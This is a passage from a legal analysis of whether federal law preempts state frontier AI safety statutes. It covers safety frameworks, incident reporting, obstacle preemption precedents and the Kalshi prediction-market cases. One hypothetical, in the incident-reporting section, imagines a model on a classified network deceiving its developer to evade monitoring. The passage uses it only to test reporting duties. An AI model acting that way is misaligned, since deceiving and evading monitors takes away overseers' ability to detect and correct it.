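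*GenBioPro* is hard to reconcile fully with *Bartlett*, which the majority did not cite. Under *Bartlett*, a state can't defend a labelling duty by telling the manufacturer to leave the market, yet *GenBioPro* lets a state close most of the market itself. The best explanation is probably that *Bartlett* involved contradictory duties that the manufacturer could avoid only by withdrawing its product, while West Virginia's ban did not require anything that federal law prohibited. But Boranian, a lawyer who writes about drug and device litigation, recalls that a court blocked an earlier state ban on an FDA-approved painkiller because federal law impliedly preempted it. Law professor Greer Donley said in Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Drug Ruling Unlikely to End Debate on State Oversight* (2025) that the *GenBioPro* ruling "theoretically provides support for banning other FDA-approved drugs."

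The Fourth Circuit issued its mandate, the order that puts a ruling into effect, on September 5, 2025, according to the filings listed in Georgetown Law's *GenBioPro v. Raynes et al*. The same court is now deciding, in a North Carolina case, how broadly the ruling applies. North Carolina permits some medication abortions but requires in-person visits and bars non-physicians from prescribing the drug. The FDA once imposed both restrictions and later dropped them. In June 2024 a trial judge blocked the state rules that the FDA had considered and rejected, and left others in force.

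In *Supplemental Brief for Amy Bryant, M.D.* (Mezzina, Temkin and Masiello, 2026), the doctor who brought the North Carolina case argues only that a state can't reimpose particular restrictions that the FDA has rejected, not that the FDA's authority is exclusive. Her lawyers note that the trial judge in *GenBioPro* struck down West Virginia's separate ban on prescribing mifepristone by telemedicine, a ruling that was not part of the appeal. They also cite a Fourth Circuit panel decision on drug discounts, but the full court agreed in May 2026 to rehear that case (AHLA, *Full Fourth Circuit to Review Block on West Virginia Law*, 2026).

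At the October 2026 hearing, Judge Henry Floyd asked whether it would be strange for a near-total ban to survive while milder restrictions fell. The lawyer defending North Carolina's rules said yes, according to Kokai's *NC case reminds us that court battles over abortion are far from over*. The court had not ruled when that article appeared in November. Strictly speaking, Bryant's case does not meet the *Florida Lime* test either, because a doctor can obey both laws by seeing the patient in person, just as a grower could pick later. Bryant's better argument concerns federal purposes: the state is undoing a balance that Congress told the FDA to strike.

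### The test, step by step

A court working through these precedents would ask roughly the following questions.

1. What exactly does the state law require the company to do? The answer must be a particular duty, such as printing a warning, because a company may be able to obey most of a statute and not one of its clauses.
2. Does federal law forbid that act, or require something that the company can't combine with it? The federal rule must carry the force of law. Permission to do what the state forbids is not enough.
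3. Can the company satisfy both laws by doing more, waiting longer or changing how it works? If so, the defence fails. The state can't answer that the company is free to shut down the business.
4. Can the company do this on its own authority? If it needs a federal agency's permission first, *Mensing* treats compliance as impossible, even if the agency might well agree.
5. If the company can act alone but says that the agency would have stopped it, did it give the agency the full case for acting, and did the agency refuse in a legally binding way?

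The last two questions place very different burdens on companies. A company that needs federal permission to comply with state law can win without asking for it, but one that can act alone may have to ask and be formally refused. A developer that wants to use the defence would therefore prefer a federal rule that prevents it from acting without permission.

### Publishing a safety framework

All three state acts require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and no federal statute or regulation generally forbids this. No federal agency has to approve the text, so a developer has even more freedom than a brand-name drug maker, which must file an application when it strengthens a warning. The impossibility defence therefore fails at the second question for almost everything in a typical framework.

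Secrecy laws could forbid a developer from publishing particular passages, such as a description of a classified test, but the redaction clauses let it leave those out and publish the rest. The developer wouldn't need a federal agency's permission to do so.

A developer's duty to follow its own framework is a slightly harder case. A binding federal order to deploy a model without a safeguard that the framework promises would conflict with that duty, but the developer can amend the framework and publish its reasons. If the order were secret, the developer could probably redact those reasons. It would have a real impossibility argument only if the order also stopped it from changing the framework.

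Federal approval of a model would not change the analysis. After *GenBioPro*, a developer could hardly argue that passing the voluntary federal review created in June 2026 gave it a right to release the model free of state conditions. FDA approval, which is mandatory and follows years of testing, did not give GenBioPro a right to sell its drug in West Virginia.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is more likely to conflict with federal law, because the redaction clauses don't cover reports to state officials, though most reports would not. If thieves steal the weights of a commercial model and someone dies as a result, federal law does not generally stop the developer from telling California, New York or Illinois. If federal law also required the developer to report the event to the federal government, it could send both reports.

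The difficult case is an incident on a classified system. Suppose a model on a secret military network deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. State law requires a report, but federal law makes it a crime to pass classified information to people who aren't cleared to receive it.

A court would first look for a report that complies with both rules. SB 53 requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description and whether the model was in internal use. A developer could perhaps supply all of that without classified detail, in which case the impossibility defence fails. But if the existence of the system is itself secret, no truthful report may be possible. Only the federal government could clear a state official to read such a report or declassify the facts. Under *Mensing*, the developer would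 not have to show that it had asked the government to do either.

The state deadlines strengthen this argument. If an agency takes a month to review a proposed disclosure, the developer cannot meet any of the three deadlines, even if the agency eventually approves the disclosure in full. But preemption would excuse the developer from only the part of the duty that conflicts with federal law, and perhaps only until the review ended. The developer would still have to report its other incidents.

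An informal request would not have the same effect. If a federal official telephoned a developer and asked it to keep an incident quiet, the company might have good commercial reasons to agree, but *Albrecht* is strong authority against treating the request as law. A contractual promise of secrecy raises a separate problem, because contract terms are not automatically federal law. California partly avoids this problem with an exception for federal contracts that strictly conflict with SB 53.

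### What federal command would make compliance impossible?

The clearest example of such a conflict would be a federal statute or valid regulation that required developers to report AI incidents to one federal agency and prohibited them from telling anyone else. A developer could not obey it and also obey a state law that required incident reports. If the federal rule only required reports to the agency, or only provided that the agency would keep them confidential, developers could still report to the state.

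For safety frameworks, the closest parallel to the generic drug label would be a federal document with fixed contents. If a regulation prescribed the document's text and banned additions, a developer could not add the topics that California requires. If the regulation set only minimum contents, the developer could add those topics and obey both laws, just as the avocado growers could obey both by waiting until their fruit had enough oil.

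Congress could also make developers get federal approval before publishing a framework. As in *Wyeth*, the outcome would then depend on whether they could act before the agency approved. If developers had to wait for approval, they would be in the position of generic drug makers and would probably win on preemption. If they could publish first and seek approval later, they would have to show that the agency had formally rejected the material the state required, or would have rejected it after seeing the full case for including it.

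For it to be impossible to obey both laws, federal law must forbid the same act that the state requires. The Federal Trade Commission's theory that some state AI laws force companies to deceive consumers describes this kind of conflict, since federal law prohibits deception. But the frontier laws require developers to make truthful disclosures about risk and don't dictate how models answer. A federal policy against burdensome AI regulation does cover the frontier laws, but it doesn't forbid a developer to publish or report anything.

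## When does a state law obstruct a federal purpose?

A company that can obey both state and federal law may still win a preemption challenge if the state law undermines what Congress set out to do. A challenger to a state frontier AI law would probably lead with this argument, since almost nothing in those laws makes it impossible to obey federal law. The outcome is harder to predict than that of an impossibility claim, because a judge has to decide what Congress wanted and how much interference is too much, and the Supreme Court has never offered a formula for either.

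### *Hines v. Davidowitz* and the search for a purpose

The obstacle test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). In 1939 Pennsylvania ordered most adult foreign nationals to register every year, pay a dollar, carry an identity card and show it to any police officer who asked. A lower court had already blocked the law when Congress passed its own registration act in 1940. The federal act required people to register once and be fingerprinted, but not to carry a card. It kept the records secret and punished only people who wilfully failed to register.

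A person could register with both governments without breaking either law, but the majority held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its act because the act was "an obstacle to the accomplishment and execution" of what Congress intended. Justice Hugo Black conceded that no "rigid formula" could settle such disputes.

Black found much of the federal purpose outside the statute's text, in the political uproar over the Alien Acts of 1798 and the many registration bills that Congress had failed to pass. Critics of those bills particularly disliked the identity cards. The congressman who introduced the 1940 bill had told a committee that he had tried to leave out anything likely to cause controversy. Black concluded that Congress was steering "a middle path": it wanted information about foreign residents but did not want to expose law-abiding people to constant police questioning. Pennsylvania's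 law required the identity cards that Congress had left out.

The subject of the law also mattered. Registration affected personal liberty and relations with other countries, where federal authority is strongest. Black contrasted it with state food laws "regulating the labels on cans". A duty to publish a safety plan is closer to a labeling law, though a challenger would stress how much AI now matters to foreign policy.

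*Hines* is an awkward basis for the test because the Supreme Court described it as a field preemption case in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). If it was, the sentence that judges quote in nearly every obstacle case was not necessary to the decision. But judges still use Black's method. According to Adkins and colleagues, the Court has used statutory text, structure and legislative history to find a purpose. To find a regulation's purpose, judges also read the agency's explanations of the regulation.

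### Airbags and seat belts

Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. She sued, arguing that the design was negligent. The federal safety standard let carmakers choose among several passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, which work without any action by the occupant. It phased in the requirement, starting with at least 10% of each company's new cars. Honda could have fitted airbags in every car without breaking the federal rule, so it had no impossibility defence.

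In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), five justices held that federal law preempted Geier's claim anyway. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied on the regulation's history and the Department of Transportation's comments. Adkins and colleagues explain that these indicated the department wanted a "variety and mix" of restraints on the road, to lower costs, encourage better technology and give the public time to accept airbags. A state-law rule requiring an airbag in every such car would have prevented that mix.

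The federal statute had a savings clause that appeared to protect Geier's suit. Under it, meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The majority read this clause as only keeping lawsuits like Geier's outside the statute's express preemption clause, which barred states from setting safety standards different from the federal ones. The ordinary rule that state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law still applied. So a state can't assume that a savings clause protects its law from every preemption claim.

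The Court limited *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. The federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat, and her family argued that Mazda should have installed a lap-and-shoulder belt. As in *Geier*, state law would have removed a choice that a federal regulation gave carmakers.

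All eight participating justices ruled for the family, and Breyer again wrote the main opinion. The department favored lap-and-shoulder belts in every seat but left them optional in this one, mainly because of their cost and partly because the mounts might get in the way of people getting in and out. Giving manufacturers that choice was therefore not a "significant" objective of the regulation. Breyer added that if a judgment about cost were enough to preempt state law, every federal minimum standard would become a maximum, because regulators nearly always consider cost. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* described the result as trimming preemption in product liability cases.

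After *Williamson*, a company needs evidence that the regulator valued an option for a reason that the state law would defeat in order to show obstruction. Showing only that federal law left the option open is not enough.

### How much interference is too much?

The Court considered the threshold again in *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting*. An Arizona law allowed the state to suspend or revoke the business licences of companies that knowingly employed people who had no right to work in the country. A 1986 federal statute generally barred states from penalising such employers but made an exception for "licensing and similar laws". The Chamber, a business association, argued that the threat of losing a licence upset the balance Congress had struck between deterring illegal hiring and avoiding discrimination, invasions of privacy and burdens on employers.

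The Supreme Court (2011) upheld the Arizona law by five votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the Chamber's precedents all concerned distinctly federal subjects, such as foreign policy and patents, and state actions that "directly interfered" with a federal programme. In one of them, from 2001, a state claim for fraud on the Food and Drug Administration would have led companies to send the agency large amounts of information it did not want. Arizona's law did not change how the federal system operated. Roberts wrote that a challenger must meet a "high threshold". States like to quote that phrase, but the passage had the support of only four justices, because Justice Clarence Thomas, who supplied the fifth vote, did not join it.

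A year later, *Arizona* made the test easier to meet. The state had made it a crime for unauthorised immigrants to seek or perform work, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $2,500 fine. The 1986 federal statute punished employers but did not make it a crime simply to work without authorisation, and it had no provision on whether states could make it one.

In Arizona v. United States, the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had deliberately chosen not to impose criminal penalties on unauthorized workers. A commission that Congress had set up had called such penalties "unnecessary and unworkable", and Congress had debated and rejected them. Arizona shared the federal goal of deterring illegal work, but the Court held that a "conflict in technique" can disrupt a federal scheme as much as a conflict over goals. A company challenging a state AI law would quote this passage early to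 answer the argument, which states could make, that they share the federal government's interest in safe AI.

*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) weakened some of the arguments that *Arizona* had given challengers. Kansas had convicted three men of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they started jobs. The men argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal officials' freedom to decide whom to charge. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that overlap between state and federal crimes did not "even begin to make a case for conflict preemption", and that the Supremacy Clause gives no priority to the "preferences of federal officers".

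Alito also read *Arizona* more narrowly, to mean that Congress had in effect given unauthorised workers a right not to face criminal punishment for working, and that Arizona had violated that right. This reading brings *Arizona* closer to *Felder v. Casey* (1988), in which a state required people to file written notice of a claim before suing its officials for civil rights violations. The Court held that the requirement obstructed a right to sue that Congress had created. No federal statute gives AI developers a comparable right to build or release models without disclosing their safety plans.

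In the Supreme Court case *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, on private land in Virginia, but state law banned uranium mining. The company argued that the ban obstructed Congress's aim of developing nuclear power and disrupted the balance federal law struck between that aim and safety. Federal regulators control uranium milling and the storage of the radioactive waste it produces, but not conventional mining on private land.

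The company lost six to three, though no opinion had a majority. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for three justices, applied the existing obstacle test. She reasoned that because the federal government did not regulate this kind of mining, it had "struck no balance" that Virginia could upset. She added that the ban did not cut off the country's uranium supply, since the federal government could still develop uranium on public land or acquire private deposits. Justice Neil Gorsuch, also writing for three, questioned whether courts should consider unwritten purposes at all.

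### Thomas's objection and the reply to it

Justice Harlan Stone raised the same doubt in his dissent in *Hines*, the case that set out the test. He warned judges against striking down state laws over their own "conceptions of a policy which Congress has not expressed". Thomas quoted the warning in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), where he agreed that the family should win but thought the savings clause alone was enough to decide the case.

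Thomas objected to the majority's method. Only laws are supreme, he wrote, "not the unenacted hopes and dreams of the Department of Transportation". The majority had consulted a 1989 notice in the Federal Register, a 1994 letter and the government's current position to determine how strongly officials had felt about a choice they had given carmakers some 20 years earlier. The same kinds of evidence had produced the opposite answer in *Geier*, although the regulation's text did not distinguish between the two choices.

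His more fundamental argument is that both houses of Congress must pass the same text and present it to the president, and nobody votes on a purpose. Gorsuch developed this in *Virginia Uranium*, reasoning that members of Congress support a bill for different and sometimes contradictory reasons and often have to compromise their aims to get it passed. A judge who pursues one of those aims beyond the text may undo the compromise that won the votes.

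In his *Garcia* concurrence, which Gorsuch joined, Thomas proposed asking only whether the ordinary meanings of the federal and state laws directly conflict. This test seems to reach a little further than physical impossibility, since he would also give effect to policies that "necessarily follow from" a statute's text. It would not cover the federal goal of a mix of restraints in *Geier*.

Defenders of obstacle preemption usually reply that a state can defeat a federal scheme without contradicting its text. *Hines* quoted a 1912 decision saying that what a statute necessarily implies has as much force as what it expresses. Breyer gave an example in his partial dissent in *Kansas v. Garcia*. Federal law bars states from using the federal work-authorisation form to police fraud by people seeking jobs. New employees usually fill in their tax forms at about the same time, and anyone hiding their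 status will put the same false number on both. Breyer therefore thought that letting Kansas prosecute over the tax forms opened "a colossal loophole". He thought the majority's reading would make the federal restriction largely ineffective, because a state could get around it by issuing its own copy of the form.

Roberts argued similarly in his *Virginia Uranium* dissent that a state barred from regulating the safety of uranium milling should not be able to get the same result by banning the mining that precedes it. Both dissents were about field preemption, since they concerned areas that federal law had allegedly occupied, but the worry about evasion applies equally to obstacle preemption.

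The reply is partly persuasive. Courts seem to need some inference from a statute's structure to stop determined states from undermining federal schemes, and in *Garcia* Breyer at least started from a written restriction. The reply is a much weaker justification for deciding a case on how much an agency cared about one of its own rules. Thomas's criticism is most convincing when the claimed purpose appears only in letters, preambles and lawyers' briefs.

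His view has not won a majority. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Gorsuch's opinion in *Virginia Uranium*, but not Thomas's concurrence in *Garcia*, and in April 2026 he joined the dissenters who favoured preemption in *Hencely*. The obstacle test remains the law, but a company using it against a state AI statute would probably lose the votes of Thomas and Gorsuch, and would then need five of the other seven justices.

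### Which federal AI statutes could supply a purpose?

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of an annual defence bill, is the most promising source of a federal purpose that state frontier AI laws might obstruct. Its stated purposes include keeping the United States ahead in AI research, leading the world in the development and use of trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce for AI and coordinating federal research. It pursues them mainly through committees, research institutes and funding programmes.

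In the same legislation, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to develop a "voluntary" framework for managing the risks of AI with help from industry and other organisations. NIST published the framework in January 2023. NIST's general statute also gives it the job of coordinating federal, state and private work on technical standards, including ways of checking that products meet them, to avoid needless duplication.

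Other federal AI statutes are less useful to a challenger. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 deal with federal agencies' own use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. None of these statutes regulates how a private developer tests a frontier model or when it may release one.

### The argument that state safety duties are an obstacle

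The argument that state laws obstruct a federal purpose is stronger if it relies on the word "voluntary" and not only on the goal of American leadership in AI. Congress considered how to manage AI risk and chose a method in which NIST would write guidance with industry, companies would decide what to adopt, and the guidance would improve as they learned what worked. The states have made a similar exercise a legal duty, and a large developer that departs from its own published framework can face civil penalties.

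Those penalties could give a developer that might have tried an ambitious safeguard, and reported honestly if it failed, a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Companies would then publish more cautious frameworks, and NIST would have less experience to learn from. The challenger could cite *Arizona* on conflicts of technique and *Geier* on the value of letting companies try different approaches. It could also argue that competition with China gives AI some of the foreign policy importance that alien registration had in *Hines*.

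The prediction about company behaviour is plausible, but the legal argument is much weaker. A developer could support the prediction with evidence, for instance by showing that firms cut commitments from their frameworks after SB 53 took effect.

*Whiting* is the main reason to doubt that state AI safety laws obstruct a federal purpose. Arizona required employers to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether new employees may work. Congress had barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from making private employers use it unless they had previously broken federal law. The Chamber of Commerce argued that compulsory use frustrated Congress's wish for a reliable system that would not burden employers. The Court upheld Arizona's requirement, reading the restriction as a limit on what the Secretary could do and "nothing more". If a state may compel companies to use a federal programme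 that Congress made voluntary, it can presumably compel them to write a safety plan. A challenger to the AI laws would also have less statutory text to support its case than the Chamber had, because telling NIST to produce a voluntary framework does not forbid anyone to impose a mandatory one.

*Geier* does not show that the state AI laws obstruct a federal purpose. A verdict for Alexis Geier would have favoured airbags over other passive restraints, while the state AI laws let each developer choose its own safeguards and danger thresholds. A developer whose approach fails can amend its framework and publish its reasons. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which gives them a reason to consult NIST's work.

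The other stated purposes are too general to decide a case. If any state law that made AI development more expensive obstructed American leadership, state taxes, wage rules and limits on power plants would all be vulnerable. The 2020 act also lists trustworthy AI as a goal, and states can argue that safety disclosures serve it. To rule for the challenger, a judge would have to rank goals that Congress listed side by side, which is the kind of guesswork Gorsuch warned against. Ginsburg's narrower reasoning leads to the same result, because the federal government does not regulate frontier developers and so has struck no balance between safety and speed.

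The challenger also lacks the kind of legislative history that was decisive in *Arizona*. Congress passed the 2020 act almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and nothing in its text suggests that legislators considered and rejected compulsory safety plans for frontier developers. Congress's later inaction is not a substitute, because the Court in *Arizona* distinguished "federal inaction alone" from inaction that is part of a wider federal scheme.

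Illinois's yearly audit requirement is probably the state duty most vulnerable to a claim that it obstructs a federal purpose. It imposes a particular way of checking compliance, and NIST has a statutory role in reducing duplicated checks. However, a law that tells NIST to coordinate with the states implies that states will have their own standards.

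## What do the prediction-market cases show?

Kalshi, which runs an online exchange for trading on future events, has a much stronger preemption argument than any AI developer. A federal statute gives one agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain trades, and that agency has licensed Kalshi's exchange and sides with the company in court. Even so, two of the three federal appeals courts that had ruled by early November 2026 let states apply their gambling laws to Kalshi.

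### Event contracts and Kalshi's licence

An event contract pays out if a stated event happens. A trader might buy "yes" or "no" on whether an earthquake will strike a certain city on a certain date, and the price moves with traders' estimates of the odds. Event contracts are a type of derivative, a financial instrument whose value depends on something else. Businesses have long used derivatives to protect themselves against risks such as a fall in the price of grain.

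Congress began regulating grain futures in 1922 and renamed the statute the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936. States regulated futures trading too, until Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1974 and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over trading on the exchanges it licenses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended that jurisdiction to "swaps". The definition includes contracts that depend on "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

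The Commission licensed Kalshi's exchange in 2020 after a nine-month review. A licensed exchange can list a new contract without approval by certifying that it follows the rules, and trading can start the next business day. The Commission may prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve subjects such as terrorism, war or "gaming". Soon after Dodd-Frank, it adopted a regulation under which exchanges "shall not list" gaming contracts.

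Kalshi started offering sports contracts anyway in January 2025, and they accounted for more than 90% of its trades that year. In 2024, during a dispute with the Commission over election contracts, its lawyers had told an appeals court that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". Kalshi won that dispute at trial, and the Commission dropped its appeal in May 2025, according to City Journal.

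According to *Prediction Markets at a Crossroads* (2026), a survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the lawsuits depend on whether sports contracts are swaps and, if so, whether the Commission's exclusive jurisdiction displaces state law.

### New Jersey: a win for Kalshi

New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in March 2025, citing state laws that restrict betting on college sports and carry fines of up to $100,000. Kalshi sued, and a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the lawsuit continues. New Jersey appealed, and the Third Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one on April 6, 2026, in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to hold that the Commodity Exchange Act preempts state gambling laws applied to sports contracts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

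The ruling was preliminary, so Kalshi had to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which in the Third Circuit means "significantly better than negligible" and not necessarily more likely than not. But Judge David Porter, writing for the majority, did not sound tentative when he held that both field and conflict preemption apply.

Porter first found that sports contracts are swaps. He thought the definition required only that an event could have financial consequences, and the result of a game can have them for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities.

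The field preemption outcome depended on how the court described the field. New Jersey said the field was gambling, which states have always regulated. Porter said it was trading on federally licensed exchanges. The Act gives the Commission exclusive jurisdiction over that trading, and its savings clause preserves state regulators' authority "except as hereinabove provided". Another clause preserves state courts' jurisdiction, but Porter read it as protecting ordinary lawsuits, such as fraud suits.

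Porter's reasoning on conflict preemption was much shorter. He reasoned that Congress had created the Commission to replace a patchwork of state rules, and that a New Jersey ban on some of Kalshi's contracts would bring the patchwork back. That made the state law an obstacle, so he did not decide whether Kalshi could obey both laws. This argument adds little to his field preemption argument, because his evidence that Congress wanted uniformity is mostly the same grant of exclusive jurisdiction.

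Judge Jane Roth dissented. She had looked up a Carolina Panthers game on Kalshi and found she could bet on the winner, the margin, the total score and whether a particular player would score a touchdown, just as she could with an online bookmaker. She would have applied the presumption against preemption, since states have regulated gambling for most of American history. Porter replied that the Act's text overcame any presumption, and that the states' tradition covers only gambling within their borders.

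Roth also thought a statute with savings clauses could not occupy a whole field. On conflict preemption, she argued that a state ban supported federal policy because the Commission's regulation banned gaming contracts. The Commission had not enforced the regulation against Kalshi, but she did not think an agency could preempt state law by ignoring its own rules. She accepted that Congress wanted uniform futures markets, but quoted a Supreme Court decision stating that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs".

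Her argument about the savings clauses is weaker than her argument about the regulation, because Congress would have had no reason to write "except as hereinabove provided" if exclusive jurisdiction left state regulators' powers intact.

### Nevada: the same clause, a narrower definition

Nevada's gambling regulator also ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025. A trial judge first granted the company an injunction, then dissolved it that November. All three Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal upheld the dissolution on August 28, 2026, in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026).

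Judge Ryan Nelson agreed with Kalshi on an important point, holding that the grant of exclusive jurisdiction expressly preempts state regulation of swaps traded on licensed exchanges because "exclusive" means no one else has jurisdiction. He applied no presumption against preemption, following the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in the Puerto Rico bankruptcy case.

Kalshi lost because the panel thought its sports contracts were probably not swaps. Nelson wrote that nobody calls a Dodgers victory an "event" in ordinary speech. He also worried that, under Kalshi's reading, everyone who bet on a football game at a casino would be breaking federal law, because the Act makes it illegal for ordinary people to trade swaps outside a licensed exchange.

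The panel also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it takes control of an issue of great economic and political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, and Nelson found it implausible that Congress had given a financial regulator authority over all of that betting through a broad definition in a Wall Street reform bill.

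Kalshi's conflict arguments also failed. The company said it could not obey both laws because federal rules require an exchange to give traders "impartial access", while Nevada would require it to exclude local residents. The panel answered that Kalshi could use location-based blocking, as other regulated companies in Nevada do, and that there was no evidence the Commission would punish it for complying with state law. The panel also found that Nevada's law did not obstruct a federal purpose. The Act allows the Commission to prohibit contracts that involve activity illegal under state law, which suggests that Congress expected some state laws to operate alongside it. Nelson added that a Nevada requirement that goes beyond federal law "does not inherently create a conflict".

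The Commission supported Kalshi in the appeal, but the panel gave no deference to the agency's reading of the statute or of its own regulation. It cited *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Commission had also proposed to rewrite the ban on gaming contracts, but a proposed regulation has no legal effect.

Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but thought some unusual sports contracts might qualify as swaps, because under the Act the Commission "may" prohibit gaming contracts, which implies that it may also permit them. He saw no need to settle the point while the ban remained in force.

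### Ohio and Tennessee: a second reason to rule for the states

Trial judges in Ohio and Tennessee had disagreed about Kalshi before both cases reached the Sixth Circuit. On September 25, 2026, in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler*, Judge Julia Smith Gibbons ruled for both states. She held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps. She also held that even if they were, the Act neither expressly nor impliedly preempts the two states' gambling laws.

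Kalshi asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the Commission's latest proposals "substantially undermine" the ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. Tupikova (2026) reported on December 2, in *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases*, that the court had refused and that no judge had asked for a vote.

| | New Jersey | Nevada | Ohio and Tennessee |
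|---|---|---|---|
| Date of appeal ruling | April 6, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Who won | Kalshi | The state | The states |
| Are sports contracts swaps? | Yes | Probably not | Kalshi has not shown that they are |
| If they were, would federal law displace state gambling law? | Yes | Yes | No |

Vladeck's November 9 newsletter, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), described the split as 2–1 against Kalshi "and growing". On the preemption question alone, the count is 2–1 the other way, because two of the three courts thought that a grant of exclusive jurisdiction displaces state law over whatever it covers. Those two courts disagreed about whether it covers a bet on a football game.

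The split may have grown since then. Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi Doesn't Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* that Kalshi plans to ask the Fourth Circuit for a rehearing, which suggests that it has also lost its Maryland appeal there.

### The Commission's lawsuits and new rules

The Commission has also sued states directly to defend its jurisdiction. In late October 2026, it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. Gouker reports that the state dropped the charges after Kalshi stopped offering sports and some other contracts in Utah. The federal lawsuit did not suspend Utah's law, because only a court order could have done that. Kalshi withdrew those contracts while the legal question was still open.

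New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to review its defeat. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take the case, as did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). A rival exchange, Crypto.com, lost to Nevada and filed its own petition. Nevada supports that petition despite winning because it wants the Court to settle the question nationwide.

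On December 4 the Commission issued final rules that "explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction", according to Yang in *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*. Kalshi was more cautious in a brief filed three days later. It described two new regulations, one of which replaces the ban on gaming contracts, and a proposed third that would refine the definition of a key term in the Act.

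In the brief, Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to wait. It wants the justices to reject New Jersey's petition, set aside the Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings, and send those cases back so the judges can consider the new rules. The Court had not acted on New Jersey's petition by December 8.

The new rules could matter more than the Commission's briefs did, because Congress expressly gave the Commission and the securities regulator power to "further define" swaps. A court can ignore an agency's opinion about a statute more easily than a final regulation that Congress authorised the agency to make. But removing the gaming ban would not be enough to reverse the Nevada ruling, which rests mainly on the meaning of "swap". States are also likely to argue that no regulation can extend the term to an ordinary bet.

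### What carries over to AI

Kalshi can cite a statute, a regulator and a licence, but frontier developers have no equivalents. No federal statute gives an agency exclusive jurisdiction over training or releasing AI models, no agency licenses developers, and Congress has not given any agency the power to define which models federal law covers. Bills now before Congress would create a federal regulator, but until one passes, a developer would be asking a court for more than Kalshi has asked for, with much less legal support.

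The Third Circuit's objection to a patchwork of state rules is the part of its New Jersey ruling that AI developers would most like to use, since they make the same complaint about state AI laws. But the court relied on Congress's decision to put futures trading under one agency, and did not treat a patchwork as a conflict with federal law in itself. Congress has not put AI under one agency.

The state laws also differ in their effects. New Jersey would have stopped Kalshi from offering some of its products in the state, while the three state AI laws let developers decide whether to release a model. Even a court that accepted Porter's reasoning would have to extend it to find that publishing a safety framework interferes with a federal market.

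The states would be worse off in one respect in an AI case, because the judges who ruled against Kalshi relied heavily on the long history of state gambling laws, and state regulation of frontier AI has no comparable history. Developers could also adapt Porter's distinction between gambling within a state and gambling across state lines, since a model released online is available throughout the country.

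The Nevada ruling is the most important of the three for SB 53, because published Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial judges in California. Those judges must now give little weight to an agency's view that federal law displaces a state statute, and none to a regulation the agency has only proposed. They must also accept that a state rule does not conflict with federal law merely because it is stricter. The ruling does not bind California's state courts or federal courts in New York or Illinois, though a federal judge in New York also refused Kalshi an injunction in July 2026.

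The panel's use of the major questions doctrine could help California as well. If federal lawyers argued that a statute written for telephones or consumer fraud gives an agency control over AI safety, a California judge would have reason to require much clearer language from Congress.

### What each Supreme Court outcome would mean

If the Supreme Court denies all the petitions, the Nevada ruling will still bind federal trial judges in California. If it follows Kalshi's suggestion and sets the ruling aside, California loses a useful precedent, at least until the Ninth Circuit decides the case again. The loss would be modest because *Wyeth v. Levine* already supports the argument that stricter state rules can coexist with federal ones.

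A decision that sports bets are not swaps would end Kalshi's main argument without the justices having to decide anything about preemption. It would not directly narrow AI developers' options. But it would be another example of the Court refusing to extend an older statute to a new industry, and every preemption argument against SB 53 currently depends on a statute that Congress wrote for some other purpose.

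States would gain most if the Court adopted the Sixth Circuit's alternative holding. If exclusive federal jurisdiction over swaps does not displace state gambling law, an AI company with no such clause to cite would have almost no basis for arguing preemption. The decision would also affect any future federal AI statute. Congress could not assume that creating an exclusive regulator would override state safety laws, so it would need to override them expressly.

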